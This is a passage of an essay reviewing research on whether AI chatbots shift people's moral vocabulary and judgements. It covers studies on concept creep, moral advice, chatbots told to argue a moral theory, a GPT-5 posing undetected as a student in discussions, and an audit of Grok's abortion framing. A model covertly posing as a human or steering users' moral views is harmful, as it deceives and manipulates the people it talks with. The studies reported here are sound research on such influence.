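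Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by the distance between two random concepts in the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

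Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers also predicted that the trend would turn downward whenever the website switched to a new version of a model, because developers had trained the new version on newer human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test, but at one switch the change was not statistically significant on four of the five alternative measures. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates were negative, but only two were significant, and the main one was not.

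Even a clear change at every switch would show only that a new version affected what people wrote to it. The new version might have attracted more requests for certain tasks because it was better at them, without having learned anything from its users' beliefs. Requests to a chatbot also don't necessarily express what the user believes. The study gives a reason to look for a feedback loop but doesn't establish that one exists.

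### Shared and personalized style

Feedback from users does not always make people more alike. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) model writing style, but not ideas or meanings. They assume that each writer has preferred rates for using certain words and constructions, and moves part of the way toward the language model's rates. A writer's conformity is the fraction of that distance they move.

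For example, when either word would do, Ana prefers "fair" to "just" 70% of the time, Ben prefers it 30% of the time and the model uses it 90% of the time. If both writers have a conformity of 0.5, the formulas give these long-run rates:

| Assistant | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Shared and fixed | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Shared and retrained on their writing | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
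| Personalized, with two-thirds of the feedback from each writer's own text | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

The fixed model halves the difference between the two writers, to 20 points. Retraining lowers the model's rate from 90% to 50%, the writers' average, but the difference stays at 20 points. Personalization preserves more of the difference because each writer's assistant partly learns that writer's habits.

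Retraining can reduce variety further if some writers conform more than others. Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers who conformed to different degrees, and found that writing was least diverse with a retrained shared model and most diverse with personalized models. They drew the conformity values at random, represented style with ten abstract features, and estimated no parameters from real writers. They present the simulations as illustrations of the mathematics.

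They also consider why writers would conform. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that sounding polished is worth 2 to each writer, keeping their own style is worth 1 and being distinct from other writers is worth 1. Everyone's best choice is then to move halfway to the model's style. But each writer who does so makes the others less distinctive, and the group would be better off if nobody moved. Doshi and Hauser described a similar dilemma among their story writers. If writers don't care about being distinct, the conflict disappears and a common style is useful.

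## Evidence on moral words and moral judgements

A mathematical model of style can predict how often Ana and Ben will write "fair" instead of "just", but not which water bills each would call fair. There is much less evidence about changes in what people call fair than about changes in how often they use the word. Linguists and psychologists can detect changes in what a word covers, and had found them in words like "bullying" and "addiction" before chatbots existed. Most of the relevant research since 2022 is about either the senses of ordinary academic words or people's moral judgements, and neither is direct evidence that a moral word has changed its meaning.

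### Three ways to measure a change of meaning

A word's meaning can narrow, broaden or change in tone. "Queen" once meant any wife or woman, "moon" once meant only the Earth's satellite, and "nice" once meant foolish. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) gives these examples and discusses how researchers try to detect such changes by computer.

One method compares a word's neighbours, the words with the closest embeddings, in texts from two periods. In the town's letters from 2015, the neighbours of "fair" might be "affordable" and "hardship", and in those from 2025 "equal" and "consistent". Researchers can also measure the neighbours' average closeness. A word that people use in a few similar contexts has close neighbours, so a rise in average closeness suggests that the word has narrowed, and a fall that it has broadened. But neighbours also depend on the topic.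 Once the town starts arguing about meters, "meter" will move closer to "fair" even if everyone still applies "fair" to the same bills.

A second method tracks the senses of a word. Annotators read pairs of sentences containing the word and rate how closely related the two uses are. Software then groups similar uses into clusters, which researchers treat as senses, and compares the size of each cluster in the two periods. Phan-Tat and colleagues point out that nobody observes a sense directly, so the result depends on the annotators, the clustering and the thresholds. In the field's most influential test set, agreement between annotators was only about 0.52 for English and 0.60 for German, where 1 would be perfect. The official labels also did not mark the German word "Seminar" as changed, although its meaning had shifted from a university department towards a course.

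Searching for new or lost senses may be too coarse a method for moral words. Some people think a fair bill depends on income, and others think it follows the same rule for everyone. Both groups would accept the same dictionary entry for "fair" but disagree about which bills fit it, so the search could easily miss a shift from one view to the other.

The third method is to describe cases to people and ask whether the word applies. It is slower and can't be used on texts from the past, but it is the only one of the three that directly measures what speakers think a word covers.

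### Changed senses in scientific papers

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, applied the first two methods to texts from before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 37,760 papers on language technology and compared those from 2020–2022 with those from July 2023 to December 2024. Of the 71,993 words they examined, 13% became significantly more or less common. Words that became more common tended to spread into more varied contexts, but the correlation was weak (0.26).

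They studied word senses by taking up to 1,000 sentences per period for a given word, computing an embedding for each occurrence and sorting the occurrences into eight clusters. "Ensure" and "utilize" both became more common. "Ensure" narrowed towards "guarantee", usually with the quality of a piece of research as its object, while "utilize" broadened from "use to the fullest potential" to plain "use".

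These are changes in how often each sense of a word appears. In the cluster with the newer sense of "utilize", 56% of the examples came from the later period and 44% from papers written before ChatGPT could have had any influence. Both senses were already in use, and the balance between them shifted slightly.

As with word frequencies, the shift may come from sentences that models drafted, not from authors who changed how they use the word. To test whether models were involved in the frequency changes, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve 3,000 passages from 2022. It favoured many of the same general words that had become more common in the papers. But they compared senses only in the published papers, so this test doesn't link the model to the changed senses.

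"Utilize" has no moral content, and researchers do not argue about what the word applies to. But the study shows that these methods can detect small changes in meaning over about four years, so they are promising for studying moral words.

### Concept creep

The best evidence that morally loaded words broaden comes from research on "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016. Haslam argued that psychologists had gradually extended several concepts related to harm, including abuse, bullying, prejudice and trauma. *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* uses bullying to explain the idea. In the 1970s, bullying meant aggression between children that was repeated, intentional and directed at someone less powerful. The concept crept horizontally when people began to apply it to new kinds of case, such as misbehaviour at work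 or on social media, and vertically when they began to include milder cases, such as a single act of aggression.

Researchers measure horizontal creep by the range of contexts in which a word appears. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018. "Addiction", "bullying", "harassment", "prejudice" and "trauma" all became more common, but only some of the concepts broadened. "Addiction", for example, became less closely associated with substances and more with activities such as gaming. Researchers measure vertical creep by the emotional intensity of the surrounding words, assuming that people describe milder cases in calmer language. According to *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024), the results for anxiety, depression, grief, stress and trauma have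 been mixed.

How often a word is used and how broad its meaning is can therefore change separately, even for words that commentators group together as overused. Most of this evidence comes from academic psychologists, who have professional reasons to redefine their terms, and it reveals little about how quickly other people adopt the new meanings.

McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, used the third method with ordinary speakers. They wrote 66 short scenarios and kept the 40 that worked best, ten each for bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. In one bullying scenario, a saleswoman's colleagues sometimes play practical jokes on her although she has asked them to stop. In one trauma scenario, a fifteen-year-old boy moves to a new state and finds it hard to make friends. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how far they agree that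 each scenario is an example of the concept. Someone who accepts more of the bullying scenarios, for instance, has a broader concept of bullying.

Among the first 350 respondents, all in the United States, the average score was 4.58 for bullying and 3.53 for mental disorder. People with a broad concept of one tended to have broad concepts of the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.47. Someone who scores high on the scale might apply all words broadly, so in a second sample the researchers also measured how readily people accept borderline members of unrelated categories.

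Concept creep makes it harder to attribute any change to chatbots. If people call more things "prejudice" in 2026 than in 2020, they may be continuing a trend that began decades before ChatGPT. *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression* continues the computational work on these concepts, but it deals with psychiatric terms. Comparable measurements of "fair", "just" or "cruel" from before and after 2022 are hard to find, and without them any claim that language models have changed how people use these words is conjecture.

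### Moral words in group discussion

Researchers have more often counted moral words than studied what people apply them to. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2026) had 217 university students discuss whether a self-driving car should swerve and kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians, stay on course to protect the passenger, or choose at random. They texted for ten minutes in groups of three. In some groups, the third member was GPT-5 posing as a student, told either to be supportive and seek consensus or to be contrarian and question what the others said. Only about a quarter of the students who had an AI teammate identified it.

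The researchers counted how many of the students' own words matched a dictionary of moral terms. The dictionary sorts words by five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They also recorded how many of the students' claims came with a reason or a qualification.

| Group | Care words, share of all words | Claims with a reason or qualification | Estimated chance of changing one's decision |
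|---|---|---|---|
| Three students | 7.84% | 76% | 17% |
| Two students and a supportive AI | 7.25% | 86% | 21% |
| Two students and a contrarian AI | 8.25% | 77% | 30% |

The difference in care words between the contrarian groups and the groups without AI is one extra word in about 240, or one in every 17 or 18 messages. Jin and colleagues found a statistically significant effect, but their test compares care words with authority words. Most of that effect comes from authority words, which were rarer in the contrarian groups (about 1.3%, compared with 1.6%), while care words hardly differed. Jin and colleagues suggest that the contrarian AI encouraged a broader range of moral considerations. That explanation does not fit the numbers well, because care was already by far the most common category and authority one of the least common.

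The rise in supported claims with a supportive AI is larger and more convincing. The differences in how often people changed their decision were not statistically significant. The groups also had different numbers of humans, which could affect how people talk regardless of what the AI contributes.

A more basic limitation of dictionary counts is that moral words are weak evidence of a writer's values. Students discussing who should die in a crash will use words about harm whatever their values are, and two people can use "fair" equally often for opposite policies. Sourati and colleagues compared people's texts with their moral values and found that people who valued loyalty used more words for sanctity, but the association was only 0.14. After language models rewrote the texts, it was between 0.08 and 0.13. Since these counts are such weak evidence about individual writers, we can't learn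 much from them about how a community understands its moral words.

### Moral advice

Experiments on moral advice began within weeks of ChatGPT's release. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot on 14 December 2022, in several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It gave answers both for and against the sacrifice. The researchers kept three of each and showed each participant one of the six. The participant then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one, the participant can switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger off a bridge.

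People who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to approve of it than people who read an argument against it. In the bridge version, the advice changed which answer the majority gave. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to an unnamed moral advisor. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but only 67% thought this was true of other participants. The judgements people said they would have made on their own still differed according to the advice they had read.

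The size of the effect is uncertain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. They had planned this exclusion, but people who remember advice may also be the ones it influenced most. Everyone received arguments either for or against the sacrifice, so the experiment can't show whether those for it raised approval, those against it lowered approval, or both.

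*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) tested a wider range of decisions with 1,925 people across two studies. ChatGPT's advice again influenced people about as much as an expert's, but not on every decision. Moral judgements that rest on negative emotions were especially hard to influence. People who worried more about making mistakes were easier to influence, but how much people trusted AI made no difference.

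Newer models still give inconsistent moral verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reworded accounts of personal conflicts and checked whether four models changed their verdict about who was in the wrong. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Adding that most people thought the narrator had overreacted changed 11.6%, and adding an irrelevant remark about the weather changed 8.1%. Some of the changes after the weather remark may be due to randomness in the models' answers.

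Advice that changes with the wording of a question is a serious problem for the person who receives it, but the inconsistency limits its influence on a community. If half of a chatbot's users get the answer that a bill is fair and the other half get the answer that it isn't, their errors will largely cancel out. A chatbot can shift a whole community's opinion only if its answers lean the same way in most conversations.

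### Chatbots with a moral theory

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots a consistent moral lean by instructing one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules (deontology) and another to reason from the total benefit to everyone (utilitarianism). Participants discussed 20 dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and, after each discussion, judged alone whether the harmful action in the dilemma was appropriate.

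A simple count of how often people accept harm would mix up two things, since someone may accept it because they care about the benefits or because they don't mind harming people. The researchers therefore used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, the harm produces a greater benefit, so the two theories conflict. In the other ten it doesn't, so both theories reject it. If *C* is the share of harmful actions that a person rejects when the theories conflict, and *A* the share they reject when the theories agree, then

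utilitarian score = *A* − *C*, and deontological score = *C* / (1 − utilitarian score).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten actions when the theories agree and six of the ten when they conflict has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a deontological score of 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. The utilitarian score measures how much a greater benefit changes the person's judgement. The deontological score measures how often they reject harm when the benefit does not determine their judgement.

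In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian one, which are large effects. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The gap in deontological scores had shrunk by about 40%, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight.

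They also conclude that participants had internalized the chatbots' arguments. This is possible, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so someone who remembered deciding that it was wrong to sacrifice a particular patient could repeat that answer without having adopted a principle. New dilemmas at the final session would have tested this. A second experiment, with 274 people, comes closer to such a test because participants also gave their views on eleven public policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Participants with higher deontological scores tended to show less support for nearly all of the policies, including both gun restrictions and harsher interrogation of terrorists. This looks more like a reluctance to approve anything new than a political shift to the left or right.

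A smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, measured judgements of everyday misconduct, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The 53 participants rated how immoral such actions were on a nine-point scale. Each then discussed four of the actions with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, arguing for leniency if the first rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. They discussed four other actions with a chatbot that avoided moral topics.

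Among the 47 people who came back after two weeks, the average rating of the actions the chatbot defended fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and was 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the actions it condemned rose from 3.19 to 4.67, but only 26 people had given any rating low enough to count. Ratings of the other four actions barely changed.

This design is vulnerable to regression to the mean. A rating of 8 may be partly due to a passing mood, so the next rating will tend to be lower even if nobody argues for leniency, and low ratings will tend to rise for the same reason. The chatbot always argued for a change in the direction the rating would have tended to move anyway. The reported results for the comparison actions can't rule out this explanation, because they average high and low first ratings together, and the opposite drifts cancel. The researchers say that further analyses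 did rule it out. A better design would choose the direction of the chatbot's argument at random.

Participants also rated how severely each person should be punished, and these ratings are more relevant to the meaning of moral words. They changed slightly after the conversation, but the overall effect had disappeared two weeks later, while the change in the immorality ratings remained. So people called the same act less immoral without clearly wanting to punish it less. The researchers explain this by noting that the chatbot argued only about immorality and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. Alternatively, people may have begun to use the word "immoral", or the numbers on the scale, a little differently. The pensioners' discount raised the same problem, because people could stop calling it fair and still want to keep it. Two ratings can't distinguish these explanations, but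 they show why a study of moral judgement should ask people what they would do about an act as well as what they would call it.

### Sad faces

An experiment with no moral content comes closer to showing a shift in a category's boundary. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.

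The program exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When a program can't predict an answer from the faces, it does best by always giving the more common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then gave that answer every time.

Another 50 people first did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more rounds in which they answered, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Their first answers in these rounds were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block of rounds. They had learned to call more groups of faces sad and were not just copying the program, because they gave these first answers before seeing its answer for the same faces. People who saw other humans' answers instead showed no such change.

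Glickman and Sharot measured the change only while people were still working with the program, and say further research is needed to find out how long it lasts. In their first experiments, people who did the task alone lost a small initial bias within a few blocks, so the bias learned from the program might also fade quickly.

The task also had correct answers and a bonus for good performance, so participants had good reason to learn from a program that seemed competent. A chatbot's view of what makes a water bill fair has no such authority, though some users may treat it as if it did. Participants may also have changed their estimate of the faces without changing their idea of sadness. If they had seen one face at a time, with no time limit, they might have labelled each one as they always had.

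### Criteria in peer reviews

In another near analogue, Abdulhai and colleagues studied what reviewers praised and criticized in papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They selected about 9,000 papers for which an AI detector classed one review as written by a person and another as written by a model. Another model then listed the strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned. Because the comparison used reviews of the same papers, any differences can't be due to the models having received different papers.

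The human reviews were 32% more likely to mention clarity as a strength, 58% more likely to mention it as a weakness and 32% more likely to comment on the relevance of the research. The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability. The AI reviews also gave higher scores, with a reported average of 4.43 compared with 4.13 for the human reviews. That is a difference of 0.3 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as a full point.

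Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that language models have begun to change the criteria that researchers use, but their data show only that the criteria in the reviews differ. A reviewer who submits a generated review may care about clarity as much as ever and not have written about it. The study doesn't include earlier reviews by the same people, interviews with them or reviews they later wrote unaided. The reviewers who delegate their work may also have cared less about clarity to begin with.

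The reviews can still matter without changing any reviewer's mind. Authors want their papers accepted, and if a fifth of reviews include questions about scalability, they will write more about scalability. New researchers learn what counts as a good paper partly from the reviews they receive. After some years, researchers could use "good paper" to describe different papers than they did before. Testing this would require tracking the standards people apply in reviews they write themselves.

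### A study that could detect a change in "fair"

Researchers could adapt McGrath and Haslam's scale to study the word "fair". They would write several dozen short cases in which a group shares a cost or a benefit, such as a water bill, a hospital waiting list or overtime at a factory. The cases would vary in whether the same rule applies to everyone, whether poorer people pay less, whether people get what they worked for and whether those affected had a say. Respondents would rate how strongly they agree that each arrangement is fair.

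Varying these features independently lets researchers calculate how much each one contributes to the fairness rating. Suppose lower charges for poorer people add 1.2 points at the start and 0.4 a year later, while applying the same rule to everyone adds 0.4 at the start and 1.2 a year later. The average rating could be the same in both years, but people would be calling different arrangements fair.

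Each respondent would also say whether the arrangement should go ahead. Comparing the two answers would help distinguish a change in how people use the word from a change in their opinion of the arrangement.

| "Is the discount fair?" | "Should the town keep it?" | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer say yes | As many say yes | "Fair" covers less than it did |
| Fewer say yes | Fewer say yes | People have turned against the discount |
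| As many say yes | Fewer say yes | Something other than fairness, such as cost, has changed their minds |

The first row is inconclusive, because philosophers disagree about whether such people mean something new by "fair" or believe something new about fairness. Respondents should also rate cases for a non-moral word such as "expensive", to check that they haven't just become stricter about applying any word.

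Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should have the chatbots rate the cases. If the chatbots' ratings match people's, there is little reason to expect a change. If they differ, the researchers can predict the direction of any change. They would then randomly assign people to use an ordinary assistant for six months, an assistant that consistently calls an arrangement fair only when the same rule applies to everyone, or no assistant. The first group would show whether ordinary use changes which arrangements people call fair, and the second would show whether a consistent assistant can change this at all.

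Everyone would rate new cases without an assistant before the six months, at the end and again some months later. The researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.2 between two groups. Assigning whole workplaces or villages, and including people there who never use the assistant, would be better because the meaning of a word is shared by a community. This would take many more people, since members of the same workplace or village tend to resemble one another, but it could show whether a new use of "fair" spreads beyond the users.

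A cheaper study could start now, using the 40 cases that McGrath and Haslam published in 2020 along with American ratings from before ChatGPT. Their survey covers words that are moral as well as psychological, such as "prejudice" and "bullying". Repeating it with a similar sample would show whether people now apply these words more broadly or more narrowly, but not why, because concept creep was already under way. It would be better to interview people in person, because respondents could otherwise paste the cases into a chatbot and report its judgements instead of their own.

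## From changed usage to changed meaning, and who controls it

If people who use an assistant began to call different water bills fair, two questions would remain: whether "fair" had changed its meaning, and whether the company behind the assistant controlled the change. The worry that AI companies have power over moral language depends on both. It rests on an argument like this:

1. Language models change how people use moral words.
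2. When enough people use a word differently, its shared meaning changes.
3. A few companies run the most popular models and can direct the change.
4. Those companies therefore have power over what moral words mean.

Persuasion's *The Humanities Are About to Be Automated* similarly concludes that a handful of companies control the infrastructure of thought, with no democratic mandate and almost no accountability. It calls this "epistemic domination."

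### Frequency and application

Most of the evidence that models change how people use words is about how often people use them, not what people apply them to. To change the meaning of "fair", models would have to change which bills people call fair, which examples they think of or what they think follows from calling a bill unfair. The closest evidence comes from the experiments in which chatbots given a moral theory changed people's judgements about dilemmas. But those chatbots had instructions to argue from the theory, and participants may have changed their minds about the cases without meaning anything new by "appropriate".

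In an abstract for the philosophy conference AAP (2026), a speaker argues that AI models are already "conceptual engineers", able to revise social concepts by changing how they represent groups of people. Conceptual engineering means revising concepts on purpose, as astronomers did in 2006 when they defined "planet" in a way that excludes Pluto. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir are more cautious in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering*. They regard developers' efforts to remove bias from models as conceptual engineering, but point out that changing a model's output doesn't automatically change its readers' concepts.

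### What would count as a new meaning of "fair"

Haslanger observes in *How Not to Change the Subject* (2020) that debates about changing concepts are confusing because participants start from different accounts of concepts and meaning. The same town may have changed the meaning of "fair" on one account but not on another.

Many people would say that a word's meaning comes from how a community uses it. On this view, "fair" has a new meaning once the town judges bills by whether one rule applies to everyone instead of by what a household can afford.

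People can stop calling a policy fair without changing what they mean by the word. If residents who judge bills by what a household can afford learn that pensioners have become richer than young families, they will stop calling a discount for pensioners fair, but they will still call a discount for a poor pensioner fair. Evidence that the meaning has changed would have to come from cases where residents believe the same facts as before but judge the policy differently.

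Even those cases may not settle whether the word's meaning has changed, because the residents could have kept the old meaning and adopted a new theory of what fairness requires. The natural reply is that verdicts make up much of a community's use of a word. If residents reverse their verdict on the discount, then on free school meals, and eventually on every arrangement that depends on income, it is hard to say what remains of the old meaning, even though no single reversal marks the point where a change of opinion becomes a change of meaning.

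Cogburn (2019), in a review of Herman Cappelen's book *Fixing Language*, connects this problem to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who doubted that there is always a fact about whether a belief or a word's meaning has changed. Early chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and their successors concluded that it does not exist. When physicists overturned earlier beliefs about atoms, however, they concluded that atoms exist and that their predecessors had been wrong about them. Cogburn points out that scientists could instead have said that phlogiston was really a kind of electron and that atoms did not exist. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the town has changed its mind about fairness or changed what it means by the word.

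Cogburn also doubts that changing a word does much by itself. If a government made everyone believe that all embryos are human lives, Cogburn argues, people would not shut the fertility clinics. They would change what they mean by "murder" or "killing" so that they could go on as before. Similarly, the town could stop calling the discount fair, start calling it kind and continue to grant it. This is a good reason not to assume that whoever changes a moral word changes how people behave. But residents can demand what is fair and usually can't demand a kindness, so after the change the council could cancel the discount in a bad year without facing a charge of injustice.

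Some philosophers would count differences of that sort as differences in the concept itself. *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (Hopster and Löhr, 2023) lists inferences and entitlements among the things that philosophers have taken concepts to be. Calling a bill unfair entitles people to conclude that those who pay it have a complaint and that the council owes them an answer. On this view, if people stopped drawing that conclusion, the meaning of "unfair" would change even if they still applied the word to the same bills. An assistant could encourage this change by regularly rewriting "this bill is unfair" as "some residents may feel that this bill is unfair".

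Hopster and Löhr describe how an earlier technology, the ventilator, unintentionally disrupted the concept of death. By the 1960s, ventilators could keep some patients with no significant brain activity breathing indefinitely. Doctors and families did not know whether to call these patients dead, whether turning off the ventilator would be killing, or whether surgeons could take organs for transplant. People responded by deliberately introducing a new concept, brain death, with ethical codes for treating patients to whom it applied.

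Rudolph and colleagues focus on prototypes, the typical features or examples that people associate with a concept. For instance, someone's prototype of an apple might be 70% red, 25% green and 5% yellow. A prototype can stay the same when a definition changes. Activists extended the definition of rape to include rape by a spouse, but people may still think first of an attack by a stranger in a dark alley. Conversely, the dictionary entry for "fair" could stay the same while the first example people think of changes from the pensioners' discount to a cake cut into equal slices.

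Language models could probably change prototypes more easily than definitions, because they supply people with so many examples. Rudolph and colleagues expect this, but they base their prediction on media research rather than measurements of chatbot users. They also treat a prototype as only part of a concept, so someone who thinks a word's meaning depends on what it applies to could accept that the examples have changed but deny that the meaning has. Testing for a change of prototype is fairly easy. People name typical examples first and classify them faster, so researchers could ask assistant users to list fair arrangements and compare their lists with other people's.

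The remaining accounts make meaning depend on something outside most speakers' heads. In *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, Koch (2018) explains that this could be the beliefs of experts, the history of a word or the nature of the thing it refers to. If experts fix the meaning of "planet", it changed in 2006 even for people who never heard of the astronomers' vote. "Fair" has few such experts outside areas such as the law on fair trials. If people began to rely on a chatbot for what "fair" means, as they rely on astronomers for "planet", its developer could change the meaning directly. People who only take a chatbot's advice on a trolley problem aren't relying on it for the meaning of a word.

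If the world fixes a word's meaning, changes in how people apply it may not affect that meaning. "Gold" refers to a particular metal, and people who call a different yellow metal gold are wrong, however many of them there are. Some philosophers think moral words work similarly. On that view, a chatbot that persuaded the whole town to call every flat fee fair would have led it into a moral mistake without changing what "fair" means. Poor households would still be paying the fee, and the company would have power over the town's moral judgements instead of its moral vocabulary, which is at least as serious.

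### Whether anyone can direct a change of meaning

In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen argues that people can assess concepts and propose better ones, but have little control over whether the new meanings take hold. Meaning depends partly on how people introduced a word and passed it on, which nobody can now change. It also depends on patterns of use, which for a single English word span billions of utterances. Nobody knows how these factors combine to produce a meaning, so nobody can reliably predict what an intervention will do. Cappelen adds that English would collapse if it were easy to change, because its speakers want so many incompatible things. Koch quotes an earlier statement of the view, which denies significant control to any "sub-group of us", and that would include an AI company.

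The point about patterns of use has become weaker now that one company's chatbot has more than a billion users. Its developer can affect a much larger share of what people write than any philosopher could. But the company still can't control a word's history, and it has no special knowledge of how use becomes meaning. It may also influence usage without directing it. OpenAI presumably never intended podcasters to say "delve", and could not have planned for them to say it less than before a few years later.

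Koch replies to Cappelen that people can have "collective long-range control" over meaning. No individual can change a meaning at will, but people acting together over a long time can change the things it depends on. Koch compares this to people's collective influence on climate change. The reply is convincing for a whole community, but one company would still need other people to go along with it to have the same control.

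Institutions can change a word's meaning faster when they have authority over a practice that uses it, as the astronomers did. An AI company could gain such authority if the council let the company's model decide which households get a fair discount. The model's standard of fairness would then determine residents' bills, whatever they meant by "fair".

### One instruction to Grok

Companies have much more control over what their own models write. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced Grok's pro-life tilt to one instruction in X's "Explain this post" feature. Grok explained each post about abortion five times, making three claims each time, and GPT-5.4 classified the 1,170 claims as pro-life, pro-choice or neutral.

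The researchers defined support bias as

share of claims about pro-life posts that were pro-life − share of claims about pro-choice posts that were pro-choice.

Zero would mean that Grok backed both kinds of post equally often. The estimate was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38, so Grok was about 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post. It rarely contradicted either kind.

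X gives Grok four guidelines for these explanations, and the researchers removed them one at a time. The guideline about challenging mainstream narratives raised the support bias by 0.20, most of the total. Another guideline, to include only context and background, made the claims more neutral. GPT-5.4 may have misjudged some claims, but it judged the claims from every version of the instructions, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference between versions.

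This is control over framing, because the guideline changed which facts Grok put next to a post. Those facts might change a reader's opinion of abortion, but the researchers did not measure any effect on readers. The audit did not examine what people mean by "murder", "person" or "right". A long trial of an assistant that applies a moral word in one consistent way would be better evidence about control over meaning.

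Even a model's own use of a word can be hard to control. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen (2023) gave GPT-4 the astronomers' 2006 definition of "planet" and told it to use only that definition to classify 100 objects, 50 of which the database Wikidata lists as planets. GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata about 98 of the 100, which Allen counts as good performance. But the definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun, and only eight known objects satisfy it. A model that followed it exactly would have rejected at least 42 of the 50 listed planets, but GPT-4 rejected only one. It was evidently using the ordinary sense of the word. Newer models may follow definitions more strictly, but a developer who writes a new definition of "fair" into a model's instructions can't assume that the model will apply it.

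### Shields on conceptual domination

In *Conceptual Domination*, Matthew Shields disputes a common assumption among philosophers that people who argue about a concept want to find the best version of it. People engage in conceptual domination, as he uses the term, when they use institutions or their authority to impose a view of a concept because it serves interests other than inquiry, usually their material interests.

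One of Shields's cases is a US Justice Department memo from August 2002, which narrowed the meaning of physical torture to pain like that of organ failure, impairment of bodily function or death. The legal scholar David Luban told Congress that the department's interrogation memos seemed "reverse engineered" to approve waterboarding. The memos left out a case that any lawyer could have found in seconds, in which a court had upheld the convictions of law enforcement officials for waterboarding prisoners.

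The other case is a 2017 bill that was presented as a ban on pyramid schemes, businesses in which people make money by recruiting others instead of selling to real customers. The bill required a legitimate business to pay its sellers mainly for sales to "ultimate users", but its definition of that term included the sellers themselves. A company could therefore sell only to its own recruits and still not count as a pyramid scheme. Lobbyists for companies structured this way helped write the bill. One of its sponsors defended it in a newspaper without mentioning donations from the industry.

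To identify conceptual domination, Shields looks for very poor reasoning, concealed interests, the use of authority to settle the question, and a refusal to face informed critics. None of these is conclusive. The memo's author, Jay Bybee, insists that it was honest legal advice, and Shields replies that people can be wrong about their own motives. Judging a case therefore usually requires evidence of how people behaved over time, including how they responded to objections.

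To apply this to an AI company, investigators would need internal documents or a pattern of conduct showing that it wanted people to adopt a certain view of "fair" because that view served its interests. X's guideline falls well short of such evidence because it doesn't mention abortion or define any concept, and X published it. A developer may also have a commercial reason to train a model to give bland answers about fairness, but wanting to please users is different from trying to impose a view on them. On Shields's definition, even a company that changed the meaning of every moral word would not be dominating anyone if it did so by accident.

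### Pettit and unchecked power

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are dominated when someone else has an unchecked capacity to interfere in their choices, including by manipulation. His theory is called republican after an old tradition of thought about citizenship, not after the American party. In this theory, domination does not require an aim. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is still unfree because the master could do so at any time without having to answer to the slave.

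Shields's starting point is closer to this than the final definition is. Shields draws on the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people live under domination if others "can determine" the conditions of their action without reciprocation. Shields's final definition adds the aim to impose a view.

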